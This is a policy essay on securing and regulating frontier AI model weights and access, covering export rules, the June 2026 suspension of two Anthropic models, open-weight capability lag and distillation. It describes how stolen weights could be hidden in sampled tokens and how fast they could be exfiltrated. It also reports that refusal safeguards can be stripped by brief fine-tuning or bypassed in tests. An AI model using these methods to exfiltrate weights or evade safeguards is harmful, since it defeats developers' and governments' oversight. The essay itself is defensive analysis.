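A rule that delays a release when a test finds danger has firmer support than one that treats a pass as proof that the model is safe. But the first rule gives the developer a reason to put less effort into testing, since more thorough elicitation can only raise the measured capability and make a delay more likely. The rule would need to specify how much effort, access and equipment a test must involve, or leave those decisions to a tester with nothing to gain from the release.

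## Controlling model weights and access before publication

Before release, a model is a set of files on its developer's machines. A government that wants to stop the model from spreading can restrict possession of the weights, their transfer, or the use of a model that stays on the developer's servers. People often call all three "access", but checking compliance with each requires different evidence. To enforce a ban on possession, an inspector would have to know that no forbidden copy exists anywhere. A ban on transfer requires somebody to watch the routes by which the files could leave. A limit on use requires the developer to know who is sending requests.

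Few rules so far control model weights or access before publication. The United States issued one on the transfer of weights in January 2025 and withdrew it four months later, and China proposed one in October 2026. The US government also restricted the use of two Anthropic models for eighteen days in June 2026.

### How developers guard the files

The chips in every data centre that serves a model need its weights in memory, so a company cannot keep the weights only in secure storage. Developers encrypt the stored copies, limit how many employees can read them, require a second person to approve access, and restrict which programs can run on the machines. Encryption helps less while the model is running, because ordinary chips have to decrypt the weights to compute with them.

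*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report for the research organisation RAND, lists 38 ways to steal weights and defines five levels of security. Each level describes the kind of attacker a company should be able to withstand.

| Level | Attacker | Resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person for several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One skilled person for several weeks, up to $10,000 |
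| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experts for several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | A hundred experts for a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A thousand experts for years, up to $1 billion |

In 2024, Nevo and colleagues thought that no company could reach the fifth level without help from national security agencies.

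Companies have since described their own security in similar terms. The standard that Anthropic first applied with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 aims to stop criminal groups, terrorists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or governments that specifically target the company. This is close to RAND's level 3, except that RAND expected a company at that level to cope with insiders too. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework uses RAND's levels directly. It recommends level 2 for models that could give serious help with biological or cyber attacks, level 3 for models that greatly speed up AI research, and level 4 for models that could automate it.

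These are targets the companies chose, and an outsider would have trouble checking whether they meet them. A reviewer can read the procedures, interview staff and hire a team to try to steal a dummy file. If the team succeeds, the reviewer has found a weakness, but a failure shows only what that team could not do with its time and budget, as with a failed capability test. No reviewer can hire a thousand experts for years, so any claim to have reached the highest levels is partly a judgement about attacks that nobody has tried.

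### How long it takes to send a model

Limiting how fast data can leave the machines that hold a model's weights gives security staff more time to notice a theft. A model with 2 trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 2 terabytes. Over a connection of 1 gigabit per second, a thief could send all of it in about 4.4 hours, so the theft could be finished overnight. If the machines can send out no more than 1 megabyte per second, the same transfer takes 23 days. Anthropic's 2025 standard includes a limit of this kind.

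The cap has to apply to all outgoing connections combined. If ten machines can each send 1 megabyte per second, the thief needs only 2.3 days. Compressing the weights to half a byte each would halve that time but somewhat reduce the model's quality. The developer also sometimes needs to move weights quickly, for instance to install a new version in another data centre, and a thief can try to exploit any exemption for this. A network limit would not stop someone from carrying out a disk, and a matchbox-sized disk can hold 2 terabytes.

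### Weights hidden in answers

A developer can't put such a tight cap on the answers it sells. One megabyte per second allows 86 gigabytes a day, or about 22 billion tokens of ordinary text at four bytes each. A service that produces 100 billion tokens a day needs almost five times as much, and a thief who has taken over its servers could hide the weights in that output.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Prevent Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence against a compromised server that hides stolen model weights in its responses. A language model computes a probability for each possible next token, and the server picks one at random according to those probabilities. If "big" and "large" are equally likely, a compromised server can pick "big" to send a 0 and "large" to send a 1. The text still reads naturally, and an accomplice posing as a customer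 collects the bits.

In this defence, the developer removes this choice from the server by fixing the random numbers in advance, so that each prompt should produce one particular answer. A separate trusted machine then recomputes a sample of the answers and checks that they match. Rounding differences cause occasional mismatches even on uncompromised servers, and a careful thief could hide data among them. Rinberg and colleagues therefore measured how much variation is normal and treated anything beyond it as suspicious. On a model with 30 billion weights, and with a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, they reduced the information a thief could send to less than 0.5% of what it would otherwise be, which makes the theft more than 200 times slower.

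For the larger model in the example, suppose that each token can carry about two bytes of hidden data. A thief who took over all 100 billion tokens a day could send the 2 terabytes in ten days, though customers would notice that their answers had turned to gibberish. A 200-fold slowdown would stretch this to about five and a half years, by which time the model would be long out of date. Nobody has shown that a 200-fold slowdown is achievable for a model of that size, but even a much smaller one would prevent a quick theft.

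This is a good tool for a company protecting its own weights, but it is less useful for an agreement between states because the trusted machine needs a copy of the weights. A rival government that ran the check would receive the weights the check is meant to protect. The check also covers only the model's answers, so it would miss weights taken by another route.

### Copies nobody can rule out

These measures can catch a theft in progress, but they can't prove that no theft has ever happened, because copying a file leaves the original unchanged. A regulator can use a hash to confirm that a file it has been given is the one it is looking for, but not to detect copies that nobody has handed over.

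Deletion has the same problem, but there is a partial solution. In *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure*, Perito and Tsudik (2010) had a verifier send a small device enough random data to fill its entire memory, then check that the device had stored it all. Similarly, a disk that holds 10 terabytes cannot store 10 terabytes of new random data and still keep 2 terabytes of weights, so the verifier can be confident that the disk no longer holds the model. But the verifier has to know the disk's capacity, and it cannot tell whether the owner had already copied the weights to another disk.

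Verifying an agreement to delete a dangerous model would therefore depend on indirect evidence, such as a report from an engineer who knows of another copy. If Sastry and colleagues are right that running a single copy takes perhaps a few dozen chips, a hidden copy would be hard to detect from its computing use. This is as much a problem for honest states as for their rivals, because a government that had deleted every copy could not prove it.

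### The American rule of 2025

Export law avoids some of this difficulty by regulating transfers of the weights. A transfer has a date, a sender and a recipient, and a government that learns of an illegal one can punish the sender.

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, best known for its limits on chips, also contained the first American export control on the weights of frontier models. It would have required a licence to send unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations to most of the world. The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025, just before most of its requirements were due to apply, so companies did not have to follow it. Lawyers differ on its exact status. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* says BIS rescinded it, whereas Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) refers to a policy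 of not enforcing it.

*AI Export Controls* (Cremean, 2025) argues that many controls on AI software would be ineffective. American law requires officials to consider whether other countries are developing the technology anyway, how a control would affect developers in the United States, and whether it would actually limit the technology's spread. Cremean concludes that any control on AI should be narrow, and notes that the existing software controls covered only niche, closed-weight systems. The argument is persuasive for algorithms and for code that anyone can download, but weaker for the unpublished weights of a leading model, which nobody abroad has and nobody can reconstruct from published papers. If rivals are only months behind, though, controlling those weights would be useful for only a few months.

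### China's draft of October 2026

China's proposal covers the same kind of transfer. On 16 October 2026, the country's commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 40 technologies to its catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports (商务部, 2026). Twenty-three of them concern AI, including large models, agents and computing clusters. The public had until 15 November to comment.

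The draft sets the threshold for large models at 2 trillion parameters (weights). Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July, has 2.8 trillion and was the largest open-weight model in the world at the time, according to People's Daily Online's *国产开源大模型参数规模冲击新高度* (2026). Although Kimi K3 exceeds the threshold, the draft exempts technology already public through open-source release or academic papers. Moonshot's published weights would therefore be exempt, but any training methods it has kept private might not be.

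The draft covers transfers of restricted technology from inside China to outside, a ministry spokesperson explained in Xinhua's *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026). A company that installs a restricted model on servers abroad would need a licence, although in lower-risk cases, such as using its own overseas cloud, it could get an automatic one, granted more or less on filing. It would need no licence under the large-model rules if foreigners only use the model through an app, a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. Publishing a restricted model for the first time would count as an export, but would also qualify for an automatic licence.

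The draft is therefore mild towards open-weight developers. It also leaves an odd gap, because it would stop a foreign company from installing a restricted model that is good at finding software flaws but would let foreigners send that model questions. An attacker needs only the model's answers, yet the spokesperson gave the misuse of AI in cyberattacks as a reason for the controls, and AI-assisted discovery of software flaws is among the technologies the draft would restrict. The exemption makes more sense if the purpose is to keep valuable technology in Chinese hands. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) links the draft to China's competition with Washington, though the spokesperson said it was not aimed at any country.

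One part, a registration requirement, is already in force and will remain so until the revised catalogue takes effect. Since 16 October, exporters have had to register the listed technologies with the ministry before exporting them. The duty applies when an exporter sells the technology to a foreign buyer, licenses it for use abroad or comes under foreign ownership or control, and in any other case the ministry specifies. It also covers exports already under way on 16 October. The exporter must identify itself and the recipient, and state the destination, the technology, its purpose and the expected value.

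The ministry learns from registration what honest exporters plan to do. Exporters do not need its approval, and someone who secretly sends weights abroad will not register. The American rule of 2025 would have had the same problem, because officials cannot detect a transfer by reading licence applications if nobody applied for it.

### Eighteen days in June

The US order of June 2026 took almost the opposite approach. The weights stayed on the company's servers, and the government restricted who could use them.

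The order concerned Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which were the same underlying model. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains that Fable was available to the general public with safeguards against misuse, while Mythos had some of those safeguards lifted and went to a more limited group. Mayer Brown cites public reporting that an American company told senior officials that researchers had found a way around the safeguards, which would give users the model's full hacking abilities.

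Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a letter that reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. It required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting either model or releasing it to any foreign national anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not limit the models to Americans at such short notice, so it disabled both for everyone that evening and kept its other models available.

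The Commerce Department regularly sends American companies private letters saying that they need a licence to sell chips or chipmaking equipment to a particular Chinese buyer, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The letter to Anthropic was unusual because it named no buyer and instead applied to everyone who was neither an American citizen nor a lawful resident.

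Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the danger. Officials had verbally described one technique to the company, which was essentially to ask the model to read some code and fix any flaws. The demonstration Anthropic reviewed had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which it said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. It added that no testers had found a method that broadly defeated Fable's safeguards, though it expected someone eventually would. Anthropic had an interest in making the problem sound small, but the government gave the public no evidence of its own, so outsiders had only Anthropic's account.

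Some observers suspected other motives. Kahn (2026) recalls in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that President Trump had told federal agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company refused the Pentagon's contract terms. Ball, who served briefly in the Trump administration, could not tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or an extreme form of national security policy. He also found it absurd to allow exports of advanced chips to China while denying the best models to Britain. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, was less sympathetic to Anthropic, saying a company that describes its product as a munition should expect a government to believe it.

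The restrictions ended in two stages. On 26 June, Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the department had evaluated "diversion risks" and that Lutnick considered the safeguards appropriate. Around 100 organisations regained access, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models*. Fable remained unavailable until Lutnick lifted the whole order on 30 June, and it returned worldwide the next day.

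In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks proactively and to cooperate with the government, according to a letter seen by Reuters and reported by DW. Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* adds that the company had strengthened its safeguards. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick wrote on X that the two weeks of work had ensured Fable's "alignment" with American interests. These descriptions are too general for an outsider to tell what test the models had failed on 12 June and passed by 30 June, if there was one.

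### Whether an answer is an export

The order raised the legal question of whether a company exports anything when a person abroad sends a prompt to a model in an American data centre and receives an answer. That question had little to do with Fable's safeguards.

American rules treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's country. According to the Harvard Law Review, giving a foreigner access to the weights would probably count. The order therefore had a stronger basis as applied to the Anthropic engineers who worked directly with the weights than to customers, who never see the weights, the model's design or its source code.

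BIS's past statements also favour the customers. In 2016 it explained that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release, and that potential access is not a release because it does not reveal the underlying technology. The rules on deemed exports exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, although a skilled engineer can sometimes work out the source code from it. Mayer Brown notes that BIS's long-standing advice that cloud computing is not an export also covers remote use of software, if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress was considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS authority over remote access. The bill suggests that BIS did not already have that authority, although legislators sometimes write a law just to remove doubt.

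The government's best reply is probably to point to distillation, which means training another model on a large number of a model's answers. If enough answers can reproduce much of a model's ability, selling them comes fairly close to sending the model. Anthropic itself has often complained that Chinese laboratories do this. But the rules don't treat object code as a release just because someone might laboriously reverse-engineer it. Most users also ask far too few questions to copy a model, yet the order covered a Canadian student asking one question as well as a rival laboratory asking a million.

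The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has raised another possibility, that an individual answer could be controlled technology if it contains information needed to develop a controlled item. This theory fits the danger better, because working attack software does the same harm wherever the model's weights are. But Lutnick's letter required a licence for the two models, not for particular answers, and it did not identify any controlled items that answers might help someone build.

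The letter cited two legal grounds. One lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other concerns military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but found no precedent for using the second provision to require a licence for all foreigners worldwide.

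Loveless's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* gives the case for the government. The argument is that export controls have always covered intangible technology, and that if officials believed foreigners could unlock dangerous abilities, it was cautious to stop access first and settle the technical dispute later. This is a reasonable argument for acting quickly, but it assumes that access was an export.

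On 23 June an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order set aside. The government lifted it a week later. American courts usually defer to the government on export decisions, as Cremean explains, so the order might have survived despite its weak basis in the text of the rules. The chip rule of November 2026 avoids the question by requiring the licence for the chips that provide remote computing rather than for the computing itself. For models, Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish a control with technical thresholds. Developers would then at least know in advance what the control covers.

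### Why a limit on foreigners became a shutdown

Even under a lawful order, Anthropic would still have had to find out who its users were. A developer sees accounts and requests, and many requests do not come directly from a person. A company may have built the model into its sales software, or may run an automated agent that calls it hundreds of times an hour for staff in several countries. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to check whether foreign employees or contractors could reach the models through such systems. Many companies probably did not know whether they could.

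An internet address shows roughly where a user is, but the order also covered foreigners inside the United States. A passport would not have been enough either, since foreign citizens with permanent residence in the United States were allowed to use the models. Anthropic would have needed documents from individual users, many of whom had no direct relationship with it. With 100 million foreign users, even a check that wrongly cleared only one in every thousand would have left 100,000 with access, each a possible breach of the order.

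Anthropic switched the models off for everyone, which replaced a rule that was almost impossible to check with one that anybody could check by trying to log in. It complied within hours, far faster than any government could recover smuggled chips or stolen weights. Americans also lost access to the models, though the order did not restrict Americans' use. Some of them had been using the models to find flaws in their own software before attackers did.

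An article in Tech Policy Press suggests that regulating access to a hosted model may be harder than regulating goods or downloadable software. This is true when the developer has to allow some users and block others, but stopping all access is easy as long as one company controls every copy.

The partial return of Mythos 5 also shows how a government can make selective access practical. Lutnick's letter of 26 June replaced the nationality test with a list of approved organisations and exempted their foreign employees. Anthropic can check a list of about 100 customers, and an auditor could compare it with Anthropic's access logs. But the list can't show what staff at an approved organisation do with the model's answers, and it would be little help with a product used by hundreds of millions of people.

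The exemption for Anthropic's own foreign employees also mattered, because they could include people who maintain the safeguards that the government wanted Anthropic to improve. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that up to 70% of technical staff at leading American laboratories were born abroad, and argue that a ban on foreign nationals denies most engineers access to their own models. This overstates the share affected, because many people born abroad are now citizens or permanent residents, whom the order did not cover.

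## Published weights and copied capabilities

Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 for everyone on the evening of 12 June because it controlled every copy in use. A developer that has published its weights cannot do this, because everyone who downloaded them has a copy.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* lists what a developer permanently loses by publishing a model's weights: the ability to withdraw the model, decide who uses it, detect and interrupt misuse, and strengthen its safeguards when someone finds a way round them. All of these depend on requests passing through servers the developer controls. Refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, changes the weights themselves, so it is included when they are published. However, anyone who has the weights can often reverse it.

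Publishing a model's weights makes some kinds of verification easier. Anyone can compute the hash of a public file and repeat a test on it, so outsiders don't have to take the developer's word for which model it tested or what the model scored. A ban on publishing a particular model would also be easy to check, since everyone could see a breach. But after a breach, the regulator could only punish the developer, because it could not get the files back.

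### What governments can still control

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, no single organisation can hold the model back. In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai gave only selected security partners access to GLM-5.3, a model it had trained to find software flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It published the weights later. A government could require such a delay by law, but only from developers in its own jurisdiction.

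Many people use open-weight models through a hosting company, which runs the models on its own chips and charges for access. Fireworks, one such host, handles more than 40 trillion tokens a day, according to SemiAnalysis. A host can check its customers, keep logs and refuse requests, much as the developer of a closed model can. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that firms providing access are often in the best position to act against misuse. Rules for hosts would also let the United States regulate some uses of a Chinese model even when it cannot regulate the developer. Sharma's *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (2026) describes a reported plan to make American companies liable for hosting such models. But a capable attacker can avoid hosts by running the model on private chips.

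Holding a model as large as Kimi K3 in memory takes 35 H100 chips, or 18 if the user compresses each weight from one byte to half a byte. The model has 2.8 trillion weights, which take up 2.8 terabytes at one byte each, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory. At $30,000 per chip, the chips would cost between about $0.5 million and $1 million, before the cost of servers and the extra memory needed for running the model. Most individuals could not afford that, but a company, a government or a well-funded criminal group could. Renting is much cheaper. At an assumed $3 per chip per hour, 35 chips would cost about $105 an hour.

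Export controls are poorly suited to stopping use on this scale. The threshold in the November 2026 chip rule equals about 760 H100s, enough to hold more than twenty copies of Kimi K3. The need for many chips also disappears with time. An August 2025 finding in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* is that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the performance of frontier models within a year.

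### How far behind open-weight models are

Publishing weights matters most for frontier control if open-weight models are nearly as capable as the closed models governments are trying to control. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap in days. He took an open-weight model's score on a broad index of ability and looked for the first day a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high.

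Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November. The model scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. By 3 December no open-weight model had done better, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. Several earlier flagship models lagged by two to six months at launch, including Meta's Llama 3.1 405B (71 days) and DeepSeek-R1 (130 days).

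Other estimates use different tests. Epoch AI has its own general index and another for hacking ability, which Barry uses in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. In July AISI tested two open-weight models on 70 short hacking tasks and on simulated company networks. It tested a newer one for *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, which it published on 8 December 2026. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and separated those with public questions from those with private ones.

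| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, best open-weight model | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking ability | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking ability | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, December 2026 | Attacks on three simulated networks | About 5 months, from June to November |
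| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

The last two rows suggest that some of the apparent catching up comes from developers preparing for tests they can see. If so, Raschka's three-month figure may understate the lag on tasks that have no public benchmark. He also points out that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with private models. The figures therefore measure how long after a closed model's release an open-weight equivalent appeared. The time since a laboratory first had the capability could be longer.

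AISI found that the gap between open-weight and closed models in hacking was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, then narrowed, and has broadly held since July. The danger can grow even if the gap stays the same, because open-weight models are now about as capable as the closed models that alarmed governments in the spring.

### What a few months are worth

The delay most helps people who can use the closed model to prepare before attackers get an equivalent. In April, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations that defend software. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that these organisations used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. By September, Anthropic's researchers judged that Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.3 was similarly good at building complete attacks. Anthropic has an interest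 in this comparison because it competes with Z.ai and sells the closed alternative. But the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation rated GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

Users remain exposed to a known flaw until they install the fix, and publishing the fix can help attackers during the days or weeks before users receive it. In a test that Epoch AI published in October, GLM-5.3 built working attacks from security fixes that Firefox's developers had made public but not yet shipped. It did this for six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each.

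Slow organisations get much less from the delay. Suppose a hospital updates its equipment once a year, on a date unrelated to the release of any model, and a repair is ready on the first day. The hospital has a 50% chance of installing it within six months, but only a 25% chance within three. A few months help even less with defences that take years to build. AISI also warns against applying its results to abilities other than hacking, so the table doesn't show how long the delay would be for biological weapons.

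Export controls will not give a government a permanent lead over a rival. Schiffer (2026) writes in *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* that they "may buy time" but cannot decide who leads in AI.

Others doubt that the delay prevented much harm. More than a month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3, Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, saw little public evidence that much had changed, and concluded that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had leaked in April. After "Black October", a wave of disclosures of critical software flaws, he largely stood by this view in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), but was more nervous about it. He conceded that "fine" might understate the expense and turbulence, but still expected people to cope, if imperfectly.

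Lambert's evidence counts against the more extreme predictions about an open-weight Mythos. But it doesn't show what such a model would have done in April, because defenders had spent months repairing software with Mythos by the time GLM-5.3 came out. What Lambert observed could mean either that this head start worked or that the danger had been exaggerated from the beginning.

### Safeguards meant to survive retraining

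If publication is only months away, developers could try to make the published model itself less dangerous. Refusal training doesn't achieve this. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a 2025 AISI finding that a few dozen training examples and a few minutes are enough to remove such safeguards. Even without retraining the model, Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, but the same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

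A more promising approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues filtered text that could help with biological weapons out of the training data, then trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. The filtered models did much worse on questions about that knowledge, with no measurable loss in unrelated subjects. They also substantially resisted attempts to teach it back, through up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens of relevant text. This was more than ten times as much retraining as earlier safeguards added after training had withstood.

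How much protection is that? By the usual formula, retraining a model of this size on 300 million tokens takes

6 × (6.9 × 10⁹) × (3 × 10⁸) ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

One H100 running at 40% of its top speed could do it in less than nine hours. The experiment therefore shows resistance to an attempt that uses little compute, which is still much better than safeguards that fail within minutes. It doesn't show what a state laboratory could do with a thousand chips and a better dataset.

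Filtering also failed when someone supplied the missing information along with the question, for instance through a search tool, because the models could still use it. Filtering removes what a model knows but leaves its ability to reason largely intact, so a user who already has the right documents could still get the model's help in understanding them.

Later work tested whether filtering would still help in larger models. In *Shaping Capabilities with Token-Level Data Filtering* (2026), Rathi and Radford filtered medical knowledge out of the training data as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge, removing individual tokens instead of whole documents. Filtering had a greater effect in larger models. In their largest models, which were still tiny by frontier standards, learning medicine took about 7,000 times as much compute as it did without filtering.

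Filtering training data, the most durable safeguard so far, works better for biology than for hacking. A developer can leave out papers on dangerous viruses and still have a good programming assistant, but the skills needed to exploit a software flaw overlap heavily with those needed to repair it. Most of the recent alarm about open-weight models concerns hacking, which filtering doesn't address very well.

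### Copying a model through its answers

Even if a developer keeps its weights perfectly secure, a competitor can copy much of what the model can do through distillation. The competitor trains its own model (the student) on the answers of the stronger one (the teacher). The student has different weights, so comparing hashes would not reveal the copying. A company distilling its own model can also use the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible next token, which carry more information than the text alone. An outsider usually sees only the text, though this may include worked solutions and long sequences of actions.

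In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude. It reported more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which is not much for an ordinary business customer, so a company checking accounts one at a time could easily miss the pattern. According to 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, OpenAI later published a report on its measures against distillation, and three US agencies, including the National Security Agency, also took action. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that outside researchers suspected Z.ai of distilling GLM-5.2 from two American models. Z.ai did not comment.

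Nobody outside these companies knows how much distillation contributed. If each of the 16 million answers were 1,000 tokens long, they would total 16 billion tokens, about a thousandth of the 15 trillion that might be used to pretrain a large model. But a small number of well-chosen answers can matter a lot in post-training, so distillation's contribution can't be inferred from the volume alone.

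Moonshot attributes Kimi K3's performance to its own changes to the model's design and training method. 佘 adds that K3.1 Pro improved even after Anthropic had strengthened its defences, and treats this as a direct counterexample to the claim that Chinese models owe everything to distillation. It counts only against that strong claim, because Moonshot could have collected answers before the defences improved, or from another company's model. Interconnects AI, Lambert's newsletter, argues that the focus on distillation overlooks training environments, which are simulated tasks that a model practises and a program scores. Chinese laboratories can keep up wherever they can build an environment that resembles the benchmark. This would also help explain why open-weight models do better on public benchmarks than on private ones.

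The disagreement affects what access controls could achieve. If distillation explains most of the catching up, stricter customer checks might lengthen the lag by months. If training environments explain it, the checks would inconvenience customers and barely affect the lag, but limits on chips would still slow training.

### A large teacher and a small student

A developer could also use distillation to get under a compute threshold. It could train a very large model, never release it, and use it to teach a smaller one that the rules don't cover.

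Companies have ordinary commercial reasons to do this, since a small model is cheaper to run. In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and said it had distilled the model from a much larger one, Behemoth, which it did not release at the time. Behemoth uses 288 billion weights for each token, and Maverick uses 17 billion. If Behemoth learned from about 30 trillion tokens and Maverick from about 22 trillion, the formula gives

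Behemoth: 6 × (2.88 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹³) ≈ 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Maverick: 6 × (1.7 × 10¹⁰) × (2.2 × 10¹³) ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Behemoth is at about five times the EU's threshold, while Maverick, counted alone, is at less than a quarter of it. The preamble to the EU's AI Act says that the total should include the computing used to generate synthetic data, such as a teacher's answers, but does not mention the computing used to train the teacher. Generating a trillion tokens with Behemoth would add only about 6 × 10²³ FLOP to Maverick's total, at two operations per weight, so Maverick would still be well under the threshold.

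A rule that applied to every large training run would cover Behemoth even if Meta never released it, whereas a rule limited to publicly released models would miss it. A verifier with a good account of the data centre's work would notice a run of that size. Legislators could also count the teacher's training compute towards the student's total, but they would need to know which model taught which. Developers know this about their own models, but outsiders usually don't, especially if the teacher's answers were obtained through someone else's accounts.

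### Whether to restrict publication

*Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) describes how both the American and Chinese governments had signalled limits on open-weight models by July 2026. Washington seemed certain to add some Chinese technology companies to its Entity List, which restricts what American firms may export to them, and Beijing was considering the export rules it proposed in October.

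The main argument for restricting publication is that publication is permanent, a point *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) also makes. A regulator can later reverse a mistaken delay of a harmless model, but it can never undo the publication of a dangerous one. This argument is strongest for a model well ahead of anything already public. It is much weaker for a model that only matches one people can already download, because withholding it would deny attackers very little.

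Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but argues that export controls can still work, though "only at the right chokepoints". By the definition used here, a downloaded file isn't a chokepoint, because nobody can refuse access to it. Unpublished weights and the chips for training a successor still qualify. Hosting is a weaker chokepoint because there are many hosts and users can run the model themselves. An article in Just Security objects that export controls on open models would require developers to check who their users were, which would end open access, and would do little about domestic misuse.

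Gomes makes the broadest argument against restriction. He expects users who lose access to turn to informal channels, foreign clouds and suppliers outside Western rules, where authorities see less of what they do. Poorer countries would suffer most because they cannot train their own models. Gomes cites a count that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which have the chips that AI needs. Elsewhere, a downloaded model may be the only realistic way to run AI without depending on a foreign provider.

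The argument about inequality is persuasive, but the evidence that use would become less visible is indirect. Gomes relies on chip smuggling and on a survey in which 69% of organisations knew or suspected that staff were using prohibited public AI tools. Both show that people get round restrictions on things that are available elsewhere. Nobody can obtain an unpublished frontier model informally unless somebody steals or leaks it, so the users Gomes has in mind would switch to another model. The outcome therefore depends on which models other countries publish. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 within days of the American order on Anthropic's models, and Schiffer warns that ending American open models would send their users to Chinese ones.

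Gomes proposes putting the safeguards in the chips, with attestation and devices such as FlexHEG. That would preserve open access if it worked, but millions of chips already in use lack such devices, and FlexHEG had no working prototype as of April 2026.

One proposal between a ban and free publication is to give open and closed models the same duties. *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) would require the same safety tests for Chinese models as for any others. An article in Tech Policy Press also calls a ban a terrible idea, but criticizes the industry's campaign against one for helping to keep open models out of the federal review. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports both sides of the debate over open models. Clem Delangue, who heads Hugging Face, says open tools can stop millions of attacks, and his company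 used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's models broke in. Papadatos, a critic, replies that attackers move faster than defenders, since a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't.

It makes sense to impose the same duties on open-weight and closed models before release, though the regulator would have to interpret the same test differently. It can reasonably give a closed model credit for its filters and monitoring. It should test an open-weight model with the safeguards removed, because some users will remove them. Duties that apply after release, such as withdrawing a dangerous model, would be meaningless for open-weight models. A foreign developer could also ignore the test, and the regulator would then have to act against local hosts and business users.

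In the United States, a rule against publishing weights might also restrict speech. In the 1990s, Daniel Bernstein challenged export rules that prevented him from freely publishing an encryption program. According to Lawfare, a panel of federal judges found the program's source code expressive enough for First Amendment protection. The court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government settled before the rehearing. The opinion therefore has no legal force, though other courts have often cited it.

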